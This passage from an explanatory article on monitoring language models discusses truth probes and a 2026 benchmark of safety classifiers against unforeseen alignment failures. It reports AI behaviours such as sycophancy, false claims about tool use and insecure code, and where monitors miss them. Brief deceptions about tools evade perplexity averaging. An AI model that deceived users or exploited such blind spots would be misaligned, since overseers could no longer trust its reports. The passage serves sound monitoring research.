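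Whether the requirements for belief matter depends on whether labels are available. If developers can test a probe on answers like those it will be used on, they need only its error rate. If nobody can check the answers, as with forecasts or disputed science, a good test result elsewhere supports the probe only if the signal means the same thing in both settings. Coherence helps in this case because developers can test it without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent signal must give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1.

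Belief also matters when people want an explanation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and gives reasons for its recommendations. A probe could predict that a recommendation will turn out well without showing whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

The requirement that the model use the signal seems to me the easiest for a monitor to do without. Ying and colleagues also think that general truth signals may suffice for monitoring. But signals can change when developers retrain a model. In a 70-billion-parameter base model, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 74% for answers changed to please the user, but only 62% after the further training that made it a chat model. Probes therefore need retesting after each such change.

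### Failures that nobody foresaw

The case for prediction alone is weakest for failures that were missing from the training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues measured this for safety classifiers, which are language models trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Existing classifiers were trained on so many failures that it is hard to tell which would be new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, including extreme flattery, false claims about using software tools, and insecure computer code.

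They also combined the classifier with two OOD detectors. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's activations. The other was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model trained on safe conversations. They added the detector's score to the classifier's, giving it the largest weight that did not lower the catch rate on familiar failures, so they needed no unfamiliar data to choose the weight. They set every alarm threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations raised an alarm.

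| Monitor | Catch rate, familiar failures | Average catch rate, seven new failures | Alarms on harmless Swahili chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90.8% | 38.8% | 0% |
| Five classifiers, highest score | 90.3% | 37.1% | 0% |
| Classifier and perplexity | 91.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Classifier and Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Classifier and both | 91.1% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

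A classifier that caught nine in ten familiar failures caught fewer than four in ten new ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors recovered up to seven percentage points of that loss, but an ensemble recovered none because its members' scores were highly correlated. In another family of models, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters and OOD detection did at least as well as one about 20 times larger without it.

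The Mahalanobis monitor flagged nearly all of the conversations in the Swahili column, which were ordinary safe conversations translated by machine. The 1% false alarm rate therefore holds only for familiar conversations. In this case the problem was easy to fix. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the monitor's data cut false alarms to 7.6%, and the catch rate on new failures stayed at 44.8%. But someone first has to notice that a harmless kind of conversation is setting off the alarm.

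The average also hides large differences between behaviours. With both detectors, the catch rate for flattery rose from 49.9% to 59.9%, but every method caught less than 2% of the insecure code and less than 15% of each kind of deception about tools. Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a conversation. Flattery runs through the whole answer, so it raises the average perplexity, but a false statement about a tool may take only a few words, too few to change the average much.
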